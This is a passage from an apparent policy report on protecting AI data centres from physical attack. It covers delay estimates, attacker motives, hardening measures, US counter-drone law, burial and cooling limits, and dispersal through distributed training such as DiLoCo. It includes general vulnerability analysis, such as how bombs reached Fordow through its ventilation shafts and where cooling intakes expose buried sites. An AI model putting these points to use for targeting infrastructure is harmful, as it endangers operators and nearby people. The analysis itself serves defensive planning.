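The three-year ceiling depends most on software progress. The model assumes that AI increasingly improves AI, so that each advance speeds up the next and a country needs fewer chips to reach the goal. Some forecasts predict much faster software progress than a three-year delay would suggest. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would rise a million-fold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. Effective compute counts a better algorithm as if it were extra chips. If that growth came at a steady rate, software would make up for a 90% loss of chips in two months.

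But an attack would also slow software research, because developers need chips to test new algorithms. Nobody has measured how much research slows when a country suddenly loses most of its chips. Gan's square-root rule is an assumption he uses for illustration. If software improves slowly, or if research needs more compute than the model allows, an attack could cause more than three years of delay.

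The model also assumes that the country keeps investing as planned. The author acknowledges that an attack would frighten private investors but assumes the government would pay instead. That would be expensive, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues put this year's spending on compute clusters by the largest American technology companies at $670 billion, about 2% of national income. The government might pay if it saw AI as decisive in a war, but if it saw the industry mainly as a commercial business it might not, and the delay would then be longer than the model predicts.

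National shares of compute are uncertain too. The model gives China about 14% of world compute at the start and 9% by the time of the attack, assuming the United States has by then restricted imports, smuggling and remote access. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts US compute at ten times China's, a wider gap than the 14% figure would suggest. How compute is spread across sites is even harder to know, because the sites Epoch AI tracks hold only about half of the world's AI compute. If the rest is mostly at smaller sites, an attacker would have to hit more places than the model implies.

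Giving most of the surviving compute to one developer would be harder than in the model's scenario, where it happens in the month of the attack. A government would need the legal power to take over private chips, and engineers would have to make clusters of different designs run the same developer's software. Banks, hospitals and other customers would lose AI services during a war. A country that had already concentrated its compute would also have less left to redirect. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to concentrate its compute without any attack, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones.

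The model's finding about the effect of a one-time loss is more reliable than its estimates of exactly how long any delay would last, because the finding depends only on fast growth and continued purchases. The three-year ceiling also depends on a particular forecast of software progress.

### A state rival, a regional enemy and a saboteur

A rival state values a site for the delay its loss would cause. The value of each month of delay depends on how the rival thinks the race will end. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the view of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, that great powers will fear for their survival if one of them is about to build superintelligence alone. Even a few months of delay could justify a large risk to a government that believed this. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the race has no finish line and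 that competitors can copy each advance. It puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months. A one-month delay would remove a third to a half of that gap, but a lead of a few weeks is worth little if the race has no end.

The attacker may also gain less than the victim loses. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's discoveries, but this contribution shrinks as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. China has much less compute than the United States, so on these assumptions it would gain less from stopping American progress than its short lag suggests.

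The rival must weigh this gain against the risk of war with a nuclear power. The United States has not made clear how it would likely respond. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI systems and infrastructure a significant gap, and recommends that the government commit to specific responses such as economic sanctions. It is also uncertain whether the threat of delay can keep the peace. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the threat of sabotaging AI would not deter countries the way nuclear weapons do. A strike on a single site would probably delay national progress by weeks at most, so it is hard to justify unless it is part of a larger campaign.

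A regional enemy can gain from an attack that doesn't delay frontier AI at all. Iran's strikes on Amazon harmed the Gulf states and their American partners. Clancy and Naugle count electricity, water and skilled workers as possible targets alongside the chips, and a regional enemy may be able to threaten all of them at once. Such threats lower the value of every site in the host country, including those that have not been attacked. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked the UAE first of their ten countries for returns on a data centre before allowing for the war, but sixth if the conflict delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs. An operator in the Gulf should therefore expect the risk of attack to depend more on relations between Iran, the host government and the United States than on which models the site trains.

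A saboteur acting alone may care nothing for the AI race. In April 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* reported that someone had shot at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had voted for a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Such an attacker may be satisfied with publicity or a cancelled project, and may prefer a small site near home to a larger one in another state. The threat of military retaliation would not deter this person, though the threat of prison might. A state that hires a saboteur, however, benefits from the delay in AI training and may escape retaliation if nobody can prove its involvement. The operator loses the same amount whoever cuts the power, so a site of little interest to a foreign military can still be worth protecting.

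## Defending and hardening a site where it stands

The American Security Project expects Americans, rather than foreign states, to carry out most physical attacks on American data centres. The cheapest protective measures work well against such attackers. Stopping a missile costs far more, and a private operator may not do it at all. The table lists the measures roughly from cheapest to most expensive, with order-of-magnitude costs for a 1 GW site that takes about $38 billion to build.

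| Measure | Threat it meets best | Rough cost | Time needed | Who may do it in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, barriers and guards | Intruders, vehicle bombs, insiders | Tens of millions a year | Months | Operator |
| Separate buildings | Fire, a single bomb or drone | Extra land and cable | Design stage only | Operator |
| Spare transformers and pumps | Damage to power or cooling | Tens of millions | Up to several years for delivery | Operator |
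| On-site power | Attacks on the grid | $2 billion or more | Years | Operator, with permits |
| Drone detection | Small drones | Millions | Months | Operator, with some legal doubt |
| Drone interception | Small and cheap drones | Depends on the number of drones | Months of training and approvals | Federal agencies and trained police |
| Military air defence | Large drones and missiles | Over $1 billion a battery | Years, unless a unit is free | Armed forces |
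| Burial | Bombs and missiles | Tens of billions | Six years or more | Operator, with permits |

### Distance, fences and guards

Empty land around a building gives guards time to react and weakens the blast that reaches the building from a bomb at the fence. Engineers estimate blast pressure with a cube-root rule, under which a bomb eight times as heavy produces the same pressure at twice the distance. Moving the vehicle gate from 50 to 100 metres away therefore lets the same wall withstand eight times as much explosive. The land is cheap if the operator buys it before construction, but may be unavailable afterwards.

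*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends remote sites to keep cities out of the crossfire if a state attacks, just as governments placed missile silos far from large towns. A remote site puts fewer people at risk, but it is no harder to hit, and the police may take longer to arrive.

Guards cost little compared with what they protect. A gigawatt site that employed 200 guards at $100,000 a year each would spend $20 million a year, or about seven hours' revenue at full capacity. The American Security Project estimates that American AI data centres need only $2 billion in total of extra cyber and physical defences by 2030. This estimate is weak because it relies on a property adviser's guide to construction costs. That sum could pay for fences, sensors and guards at many sites, but it is less than the price of two Patriot batteries.

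### Access control and the SL5 standard

Most work on securing AI sites has focused on theft. Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, means security that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first draft of rules for reaching that level. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work.

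The draft's physical rules come from those that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding secret information. Any room from which someone could reach the protected models or research is a "Red Zone". It needs:

- unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, with no windows unless safety codes demand them
- shielding that stops radio signals from leaking out, and no wireless equipment
- double-door entrances that let in one authorised person at a time
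- alarms that guards answer within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets

Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and they must escort everyone else, including repair technicians from suppliers.

These rules would make local sabotage inside the computer halls much harder. They do not require resistance to blast or air attack, although the draft names availability as a goal alongside secrecy and integrity. How many of the intelligence agencies' rules apply depends on whether the operator is worried about sabotage as well as stolen models and encryption keys. Thiergart and colleagues do not settle how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones may share. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has a similar emphasis, with confidentiality and integrity as its stated aims. It proposes SL5 sites for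 running finished models, with links that carry data in only one direction.

Protecting a site against theft can conflict with protecting it against destruction. Having few doors, cables and copies makes it harder for a thief to get information out, but withstanding destruction requires many copies and quick repairs. The SL5 draft keeps each group of machines that handles model parameters in a single facility and limits how fast data can leave it. Transfers too large for that limit must travel on encrypted drives, which makes it slower to store fresh checkpoints in another city. The draft also discusses encryption devices that "fail closed", meaning they cut the connection when they break, which protects the information but stops the work.

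Repairs also take longer at a site that must find cleared escorts for its technicians. Software can restart a training run after most faults, but someone still has to replace the broken parts. Meanwhile, the draft's rules for Red Zones would let the site leave its transformers and cooling towers unprotected in the open, because they contain no secrets.

An operator worried about both threats has to decide early. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and their first draft focuses on construction and equipment that companies can't add at short notice.

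### Separate buildings and spare parts

A campus with several well-separated buildings can lose one to a fire or a single drone and keep the rest. At the Meta site described earlier, five buildings each hold about a fifth of the chips. Wider gaps between buildings barely slow training. Light takes about five microseconds to travel through a kilometre of fibre, so an extra 200 metres adds one microsecond each way.

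Separating the buildings on a site is worthwhile even if nobody ever attacks it, because an accidental fire can spread between buildings that stand too close. In 2021, faulty equipment caused a fire at a French campus of the cloud company OVHcloud. The fire destroyed one data centre and damaged the one beside it, and the operator had to cut power to the whole campus. About 3.6 million websites went offline, according to Rough (2025) in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*.

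Separate buildings can still all shut down at once if they depend on the same substation or cooling plant. A fully fault-tolerant design, as American Security Project describes it, duplicates everything, including the AI hardware, which would add $38 billion to the cost of a gigawatt site. Land, buildings and utility works account for $12 billion of that, so duplicating only the power and cooling equipment would cost less than $12 billion. Installing one spare unit of each type of equipment would cost far less than either option.

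Spare transformers are probably the best bargain. Suppose ten large transformers each supply 100 MW, and an attack destroys one. If a replacement takes 24 months to arrive, the operator loses up to $4.8 billion in revenue. A spare in storage might cut the delay to two months and save $4.4 billion. At an assumed price of $10 million, the spare is worth buying if the chance of needing it exceeds about one in 440. Many sites could shift some load to their other transformers, which would reduce the saving but hardly change the conclusion.

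The spare has to fit the site's voltage and connections, and it should be stored well away from the units it would replace. The operator also needs a crane, a crew and a road that can carry the weight. Pumps, switchgear and cooling fans are cheaper and easier to store. Spare chips are expensive to stock, because the servers and their network make up $26 billion of the site's cost.

Operators can also build physical shields around transformers and pumps. Ukraine has surrounded grid equipment with earth-filled baskets, concrete and netting to protect it from fragments and drones. An American operator needs no counter-drone authority to build such shields, only the usual building permits. The shields would not stop a large bomb or a cruise missile.

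### On-site power

Backup generators keep a site running after an attack on the grid, for as long as the fuel lasts. A gigawatt of diesel generation burns roughly 6 million litres a day, or about 200 tanker loads. An operator could supply that much fuel for a few hours or days, but would struggle to do so for weeks while the same attack was disrupting roads and fuel depots.

A gas-fired power station on the campus can run indefinitely if the pipeline survives. At recent American construction prices, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $2 billion or more, and buyers wait years for large turbines. The station removes the dependence on distant power lines but puts another large target next to the chips. A site used only for training may just need batteries that last until the latest checkpoint is safely stored, after which the operator accepts the interruption. A site that also serves customers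 has a stronger reason to buy more backup power.

### What an operator may do about drones

American operators may watch for drones but generally may not stop them. According to Facilities Dive, the federal government treats drones as aircraft, under the jurisdiction of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Someone who jams, captures or shoots down a drone over their own roof may break several laws at once. The U.S. Senate's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act*, a bill discussed below, lists the statutes from which operators would need an exemption: those on aircraft piracy, destruction of aircraft, computer hacking, interference with satellites and interception of communications.

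Until recently, only a few federal agencies had clear authority to stop drones. The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed in December 2025, extended that authority to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison agencies. Mondaq's *DOJ And DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* describes the regulations that put the act into effect in July 2026. Officers can qualify online to detect and track drones and to warn their pilots. To disable or seize a drone, they need hands-on training at an FBI centre in Alabama and an approved type of equipment. An officer with only the online qualification may not stop a drone even in an emergency.

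Few police forces can use the new power so far. *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026) reports that the FBI centre had trained people from only 46 law enforcement agencies to stop drones by July 2026. The United States has around 18,000 such agencies. According to *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026), 29 governors have asked for more training. On 9 November the Department of Transportation announced a process for federal agencies to evaluate and deploy counter-drone equipment together. The process coordinates government agencies and does not extend the power to private companies, according to *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (Newsweek, 2026).

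Calling the police about an approaching drone is unlikely to help in time, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses the last five kilometres to a site in three minutes. To stop it, trained officers would have to be at the site already, with their equipment switched on.

Even detecting drones can raise legal doubts. The July rule lists radar, cameras, infrared and acoustic sensors as needing no special authority, but the list omits receivers that pick up a drone's radio signals. Crenshaw and Roberti, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, fear that prosecutors could treat such receivers as illegal wiretaps. The Chamber represents companies that want to use them, but the gap it identifies is real. An operator can avoid most of the legal doubt by relying on radar and cameras, though these may miss a small drone flying low among buildings.

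A private site currently needs a government sponsor to obtain a restriction on flights over it. Under a proposed rule that the FAA published in May 2026, owners could apply directly (Venable, 2026). Information technology is among the eligible sectors (DroneLife, 2026), so a data centre could qualify if it met the other criteria. In the FAA's cost scenario, over 9,000 sites obtain restrictions at a total cost of $21–31 million a year (DroneXL, 2026), or about $2,300–3,400 per site.

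A restriction keeps law-abiding pilots away, which makes any drone that remains more suspicious, but it doesn't physically stop a drone. Applicants would also have to describe drone flights near the site over the previous 24 months and be able to receive the identification signals that legal drones broadcast, though an attacker can leave that signal off.

The second proposal, Tom Cotton's Senate bill, would let some private operators stop drones themselves after federal training. It would also provide $250 million in grants and protect operators from most lawsuits, but it covers only sites that the Department of Homeland Security designates as high-risk. These must include at least nuclear power stations and important grid facilities, and CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped* notes the bill's focus on energy. A training site would need its own designation,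 although it would benefit if the substation supplying it had one.

Blanco, writing for the Chamber, explains that the SAFER SKIES Act requires the Attorney General to report within a year of enactment on whether police can fully protect critical infrastructure. If they can't, the report must recommend how to extend powers to the owners. The report is due in December 2026, and an operator planning to buy interception equipment would be wise to wait for it.

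### The price of stopping repeated attacks

An Iranian Shahed attack drone costs between $20,000 and $50,000 by most estimates. US Army budget documents from before the 2026 war put the price of the PAC-3 MSE, the newest missile for the Patriot air defence system, at about $4 million. Defenders often fire two missiles at a target to be sure of hitting it. At those prices, two missiles cost 160 to 400 times as much as the drone.

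The missile can be worth buying despite that ratio, because the defender should compare its price with the damage the drone would do. A fire in one building of a gigawatt site could destroy billions of dollars' worth of servers, so spending $8 million to prevent one is sensible. But repeated attacks would use up the missiles. A battery with 60 missiles, firing two at each drone, has none left after 30 drones, which cost the attacker $1.5 million at most. American industry made only about 600 of these missiles in 2025 for all buyers, so even a defender with enough money might not be able to replace them quickly.

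Cheaper interceptors largely solve the cost problem of defending against slow drones. Ukraine uses small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, less than the Shaheds they destroy. These interceptors still need radar, trained crews and good warning, and they can't catch a ballistic missile. A defender therefore needs both interceptor drones and expensive missiles, and should save the missiles for targets that nothing else can stop.

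No defence stops everything, and small failure rates add up over repeated attacks. If each drone independently has a 95% chance of being shot down, at least one gets through in 64% of 20-drone attacks. Over five such attacks, at least one hit is almost certain, and the average is five. Raising the interception rate to 99% cuts the average to one hit, but at least one drone still gets through in 63% of such five-attack campaigns. Better interception is worth paying for, but the operator still needs separate buildings and spare parts for the drones that get through.

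The war with Iran gives a rough check on this. An Associated Press analysis, cited by Newsweek, counted more than 115 drone or missile strikes that damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites with US equipment by the end of August. That is an average of more than four damaging strikes per site, and these sites generally had better defences than any commercial data centre. The count excludes weapons that defenders shot down, so it does not show what share got through.

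### Military air defence

Only the armed forces operate weapons that can stop cruise and ballistic missiles. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs over $1 billion, about 3% of the cost of a gigawatt site. That would be affordable for a few sites, but an army has few batteries, and in a war it would also want them for its bases, ports and cities. Each battery protects only a limited area, so a government could not cover dozens of scattered training sites with them.

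It is also not settled who would decide which sites to protect first. Rough argues that American military doctrine has no fully defined model for protecting privately owned infrastructure. The American Security Project says that data centres are not among the 16 sectors the government officially treats as critical infrastructure, and recommends making them the seventeenth. This would give one agency responsibility for their security and could bring common standards, but it would not by itself supply any interceptors.

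Air defences can stop some missiles described as hypersonic, meaning that they fly at more than five times the speed of sound. In 2023 a Patriot battery in Ukraine shot down a Russian Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile that Russia calls hypersonic. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. But missiles that manoeuvre throughout their flight are harder to stop, and a large enough salvo would use up any battery's interceptors. Air defence can make an attack by a great power more expensive but can't guarantee stopping it.

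### How much burial would cost

A state that can't stop the missiles might bury its chips out of their reach, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would be impractical. They say building a data centre deep underground takes three to five times as long and can bring total spending to "several hundreds of billions" of dollars. They give no source or calculation for either figure. They also have a stake in the answer, since their proposal, MAIM, can't work if a state can put its projects out of reach.

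Existing underground data centres provide only a limited check on the cost of new excavation, because most reuse caves, mines or military shelters. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes commercial examples below Stockholm and in an old limestone mine in Pennsylvania. A closer comparison is the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American command centre carved out of a granite mountain in Colorado. Excavation began in 1961, and the centre became operational in 1967. It cost about $142 million at the time, well over $1 billion in today's money, for chambers covering about two hectares.

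Six years is three times the 24 months an American data centre typically takes, so the low end of the claim about time is plausible, though one project from the 1960s isn't enough to confirm it. The high end, five times as long, would be ten years.

The cost estimate of "several hundreds of billions" is believable for the giant sites now planned, but far too high for a site the size of today's largest. At a gigawatt site, servers and their network cost $26 billion whether or not they are underground, and everything else costs $12 billion above ground. Burial might multiply the non-server cost by three to five, which would add $24–48 billion and bring the total to $62–86 billion. To reach $300 billion, it would have to multiply that cost by 23. For a 5 GW campus, however, tripling the non-server cost gives a total of 5 × ($26 billion + $36 billion), or $310 billion.

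Space is a smaller obstacle than it seems. A one-gigawatt site needs about 8,000 racks. At three square metres each, including aisles, they would cover 2.4 hectares, slightly more than the chambers at Cheyenne Mountain. Power and cooling equipment would take up several times as much space.

Delay may be the more serious drawback. If the largest surface sites kept doubling in power every ten months, they would grow about 28-fold during the four extra years of digging. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that expanding a buried site tenfold would be prohibitively difficult, and that saboteurs could attack the project during its long construction. Growth will probably slow, but a developer in a close race would still have to train somewhere else until the buried site opened.

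### Getting rid of the heat

A buried gigawatt site has to get about a gigawatt of heat out of the mountain. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules. A gigawatt amounts to 86.4 million megajoules a day, so evaporation alone would use

86.4 million ÷ 2.4 = 36 million kilograms,

or 36,000 cubic metres of water a day. That would fill about 14 Olympic swimming pools. The water has to come in from outside, and the vapour has to escape.

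Cooling with outside air saves the water but needs large openings. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through, the site needs about 55,000 cubic metres of it every second. If the air enters at five metres a second, the intakes must total about 11,000 square metres, roughly one and a half football pitches, and the outlets need at least as much. A river could also carry the heat away, but the site would need about 24 cubic metres of water a second if the water warmed by 10°C. An attacker can find the intakes and outlets of either system.

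The cool rock around a bunker can't replace these systems. The mine in Pennsylvania stays at about 12°C, which helps preserve documents and cool a modest computer hall. A gigawatt site would soon warm the nearby rock, which conducts heat slowly. An underground reservoir could absorb the heat for a while, but each hour would require 29,000 cubic metres of water warmed by 30°C, and a full day would require nearly 700,000 cubic metres, or about 275 Olympic pools. Such a reservoir would give the operator time to save checkpoints and shut down in good order, but not to continue training for weeks.

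Burial therefore protects the chips better than it keeps the site running. An attack on the cooling equipment stops the site, but the chips switch themselves off before they overheat and survive. If the operator has spare fans, pumps and pipes, it might restart within weeks or months instead of waiting for $26 billion worth of new servers. Spreading the outlets over a wide area would also make them harder to damage all at once.

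### What happened at Iran's buried sites

The closest real test of deep burial took place on 22 June 2025, when American bombers attacked Iran's underground uranium enrichment plants. They dropped 14 GBU-57s, the heaviest conventional bombs made to penetrate bunkers, at over 13 tonnes each. Twelve hit Fordow, where the centrifuges that enrich uranium stood under an estimated 80 to 90 metres of rock. The other two hit Natanz, which is much shallower.

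The bombs are usually said to penetrate about 60 metres, so Fordow's depth should have given it some protection. But General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the pilots had aimed at two ventilation shafts. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete shortly before the attack, and the first bombs removed the covers so that the next ones could fall inside. Fordow needed only enough ventilation for people and a few thousand centrifuges, which use a few megawatts at most. A gigawatt training site would have to remove hundreds of times as much heat.

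Officials disagreed about the result. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated", while a leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe said Iran would need years to rebuild several facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), expected very significant damage at Fordow because centrifuges are sensitive to vibration, but he also thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, so inspectors could not visit the sites to settle the question.

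Part of the disagreement was over whether to measure damage to the site or delay to the nuclear program. Bombs could wreck the halls at Fordow while Iran kept enriched uranium, spare centrifuges and experts elsewhere. Similarly, if an AI developer had checkpoints and chips at other sites, losing one buried hall would delay its work less than the damage suggested.

Natanz is the more useful case for an operator. On 13 June, more than a week before the American bombing, Israel destroyed the plant's above-ground electrical substation and backup generators. The IAEA said the sudden loss of power might have damaged centrifuges in the underground hall, which at that point showed no sign of a direct hit. A power cut would stop AI chips just as quickly, though they tolerate one much better than centrifuges spinning at high speed.

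A deeper site can still survive the bomb. Caine reportedly told senators that the United States had not used the GBU-57 on the tunnels at Isfahan, a third Iranian nuclear site, because they were too deep. Those tunnels were thought to store uranium, which needs almost no power or cooling. Copies of a model's parameters are just as easy to bury, and an operator could store them cheaply in a rented vault.

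How deep to dig also depends on who might attack. No country other than the United States is known to have both a bomb as heavy as the GBU-57 and a stealth bomber to deliver it. A few metres of earth and concrete over the halls would provide much of the protection needed against the drones that struck the Gulf data centres, at a small fraction of the cost of building inside a mountain. An operator in the Gulf would gain more from a strong roof, protected cooling equipment and spare parts than from deep excavation. Even a deep hall would leave a site's power and cooling exposed to a great power's bombers.

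## Spreading training over several sites

An operator that can't make one site safe can divide its chips among several, so that no single strike reaches all of them. Whether this protects a training run depends on how the operator uses the sites. Google has more than fifteen large sites, but a company with that many could still train its main model at just one. If an attack destroyed that site, the company would have to free a large enough cluster elsewhere and restart from the latest checkpoint. A company that was already training the model across several sites could continue at the surviving ones.

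*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls a training run "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it across physically distant clusters, and "decentralised" if a community supplies the chips and nobody coordinates it centrally. An operator protecting its own sites needs distributed training.

Ordinary cloud services are easier to disperse than AI training. *Gathering Clouds* (Herzinger, 2026) argues that governments should spread their data and software over distant regions, so that work can move when a site fails. It cites Ukraine, which put critical military software on cloud sites abroad, out of reach of Russian weapons. Herzinger discloses that he works for Microsoft, which sells such services. A planned American military cloud contract would require each provider to have data centres at least 400 miles (640 km) apart on separate power grids. By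 comparison, Amazon's zones in the UAE were no more than 100 km apart.

A large training run uses too many chips to move in this way, so an operator who wants to disperse training must combine the work of distant chips during the run.

### Exchanging results at every step

The simplest way to spread training over several sites is to extend data parallelism across them. Each site holds a full copy of the model, and the sites combine their adjustments to the parameters after every step. The mathematics is the same as on a single campus, so the model should be just as good, but the sites have to exchange large amounts of data.

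Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and the adjustment to each one takes two bytes, or 16 bits. The sites must then exchange 16 terabits at every step, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries one terabit per second (Tb/s). If the calculation itself takes 5 seconds and the chips wait for the exchange, each step lasts 21 seconds and the chips are idle for about three quarters of it.

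The operator can buy a faster link or exchange less often. A 64 Tb/s link would cut each exchange from 16 seconds to a quarter of a second. With the original link, exchanging once every 100 steps would add 16 seconds to 500 seconds of calculation, an average of 0.16 seconds a step. Distance matters much less than capacity, because a signal takes only five milliseconds to cross 1,000 km of fibre.

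### Exchanging results less often

Exchanging less often changes the mathematics, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a method that tolerates this drift. DiLoCo stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and it works as follows:

1. All sites start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for several hundred steps without contacting the others.
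3. Each site calculates the accumulated change, which is the difference between its new parameters and θ.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. An "outer" update moves θ by an amount based on the average change. It also includes momentum, meaning that it continues partly in the direction of earlier updates.
6. Every site loads the new θ and the cycle repeats.

If the outer update only moved θ by the average change, the result would be the plain average of all the copies. Douillard and colleagues tried this and got a worse model than they did with momentum.

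The main test of DiLoCo trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight groups of chips, which exchanged their changes to the model every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means the model predicts text better), against 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same time and compute. Ordinary training with the same compute reached 14.72 when it made eight times as many updates in sequence, but it took eight times as long. Exchanging changes every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

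Douillard and colleagues tried only very small models, the largest of which had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the largest Llama 3. In the original method, the sites exchange everything at once, so the link is idle most of the time and then overloaded. Every site also has to wait for the slowest one, and for any site that stops responding.

### Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo

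*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026) describes a version that removes the waiting. The chips are divided into "learners", each of which trains its own copy of the model, and the model is divided into 24 fragments. At every step, each learner sends one fragment to a central program, the synchroniser, and receives an updated fragment in return, so the whole model is exchanged every 24 steps. This spreads the traffic evenly, and the chips keep calculating while the data travels.

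The synchroniser can proceed once as few as one learner has reported, but it allows a short grace period for others. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data since their last update. A learner that has been absent for a long time copies the parameters from a healthy one and rejoins.

To test how the method copes with failures, the researchers simulated clusters in which each chip failed about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, something breaks every 26 seconds on average. They measured "goodput", the share of chip time spent on useful training:

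| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism that stops for every failure | 72% | 27% |
| Data parallelism that drops the failed chips and continues | 88% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% |

Google DeepMind's summary, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with the 27%. Comparing the 88% with the 58% is fairer, because a large developer would use software that drops failed chips.

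The loss of quality was small in most tests. Douillard reports an average benchmark score of 64.1%, against 64.4% for data parallelism. For the largest model in the scaling tests, with nine billion parameters, the text score rose from 67.8% to 68.0% and the image score fell from 56.2% to 55.3%. A smaller model did slightly worse with 16 learners than with eight, so an operator can't keep adding sites without losing some quality. Douillard, Rush and colleagues expect larger models and more data to reduce that loss.

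The researchers also trained an actual 12-billion-parameter model, with eight learners spread over four American regions. The links carried 2–5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can often provide. The run went about as fast as one with all the learners in a single data centre. Data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower, but the researchers call this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a developer planning such a run would have arranged faster links. If traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters and each step takes the same time, a trillion-parameter model would need about 170–420 gigabits per second, which is still less than the 1 Tb/s link in the earlier example.

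These results are encouraging but incomplete for an operator worried about attack. According to Douillard, training continued after entire learners were lost, and they rejoined when they returned. An operator that lost one of eight equal sites should therefore keep about seven eighths of its training speed. The method can also mix chips of different generations and add learners during a run, so the operator could bring in older chips as replacements. In one test, doubling the compute for half of the training work cut the total time by a quarter, while the same addition did not speed up data parallelism. But the simulated failures were random faults in the learners' chips, so they don't show what would happen if the synchroniser were lost. An operator would want a standby synchroniser in another city.

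Nobody has published a test of DiLoCo at the size of a frontier model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites earlier results in which using DiLoCo to split training across eight groups of chips instead of one reduced quality as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. That is like losing a third of the chips for the whole run, while a strike on one of eight sites would remove only an eighth of them. The 2026 results suggest a much smaller penalty. Until someone tests the method on a far larger model, an operator that disperses only for protection could lose more compute to the dispersal than to an attack.

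### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

A company with enough money can avoid that penalty by building faster links and exchanging results at every step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out what this would take for a 10 GW training run. Excluding cooling, that is about 7.7 GW of IT power, six times as much as Colossus 2. The hypothetical design has 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power station with 300–800 MW to spare, joined by 4,800 km of fibre.

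The design assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters that trains for 100 days. Each step takes about 5 seconds, and Epoch wants the exchange between sites to add no more than 5%, or 250 milliseconds. The sites exchange a 16-bit adjustment for each parameter, or about 1,150 terabits in total. A link of 6,000 Tb/s between neighbouring sites would carry this in 190 milliseconds, and the signal takes another 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. The total is about 215 milliseconds, so the run would finish at most five days late. The delay would probably be shorter, because the sites can start sending results before they finish each step.

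A capacity of 6,000 Tb/s is 30 times that of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but it is surprisingly cheap on land:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of fibre | $290 million |
| Network switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Whole network | $410 million |
| Data centre buildings and utilities | $90 billion |
| Racks of AI chips | $150 billion |

The network adds less than 0.2% to the cost of the buildings and racks, so cost is a weak argument against distributed training on this scale. Epoch AI considers the practical difficulties more serious: getting permits in many states, finding skilled workers for 23 sites, maintaining more links that can fail, and running more complicated software for scheduling and checkpoints. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need more communication than a long-distance network allows.

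Epoch designed the network to find electricity, and the protection it offers is a side effect. Because the sites exchange results at every step, losing one would halt the run until the operator removed it from the group. If the sites were equal in size, a run that takes 100 days on 22 sites would take about 105 days on 21. The sites in the design differ in size, so losing one would remove between 3% and 8% of the total power.

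### Training over the internet

The most extreme form of dispersal would connect thousands of small data centres or home computers over the internet, leaving no site worth bombing. However, home connections typically upload at only about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years at that speed using plain data parallelism.

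DiLoCo and compression make training over the internet possible. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, was trained this way on chips that worked alone for 38 minutes and then exchanged results for seven. At the end of 2025, the largest internet runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest ordinary ones. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch thinks they are unlikely to catch up before 2030, mainly because nobody could gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have trained a model of GPT-4's generation, but nothing near today's frontier.

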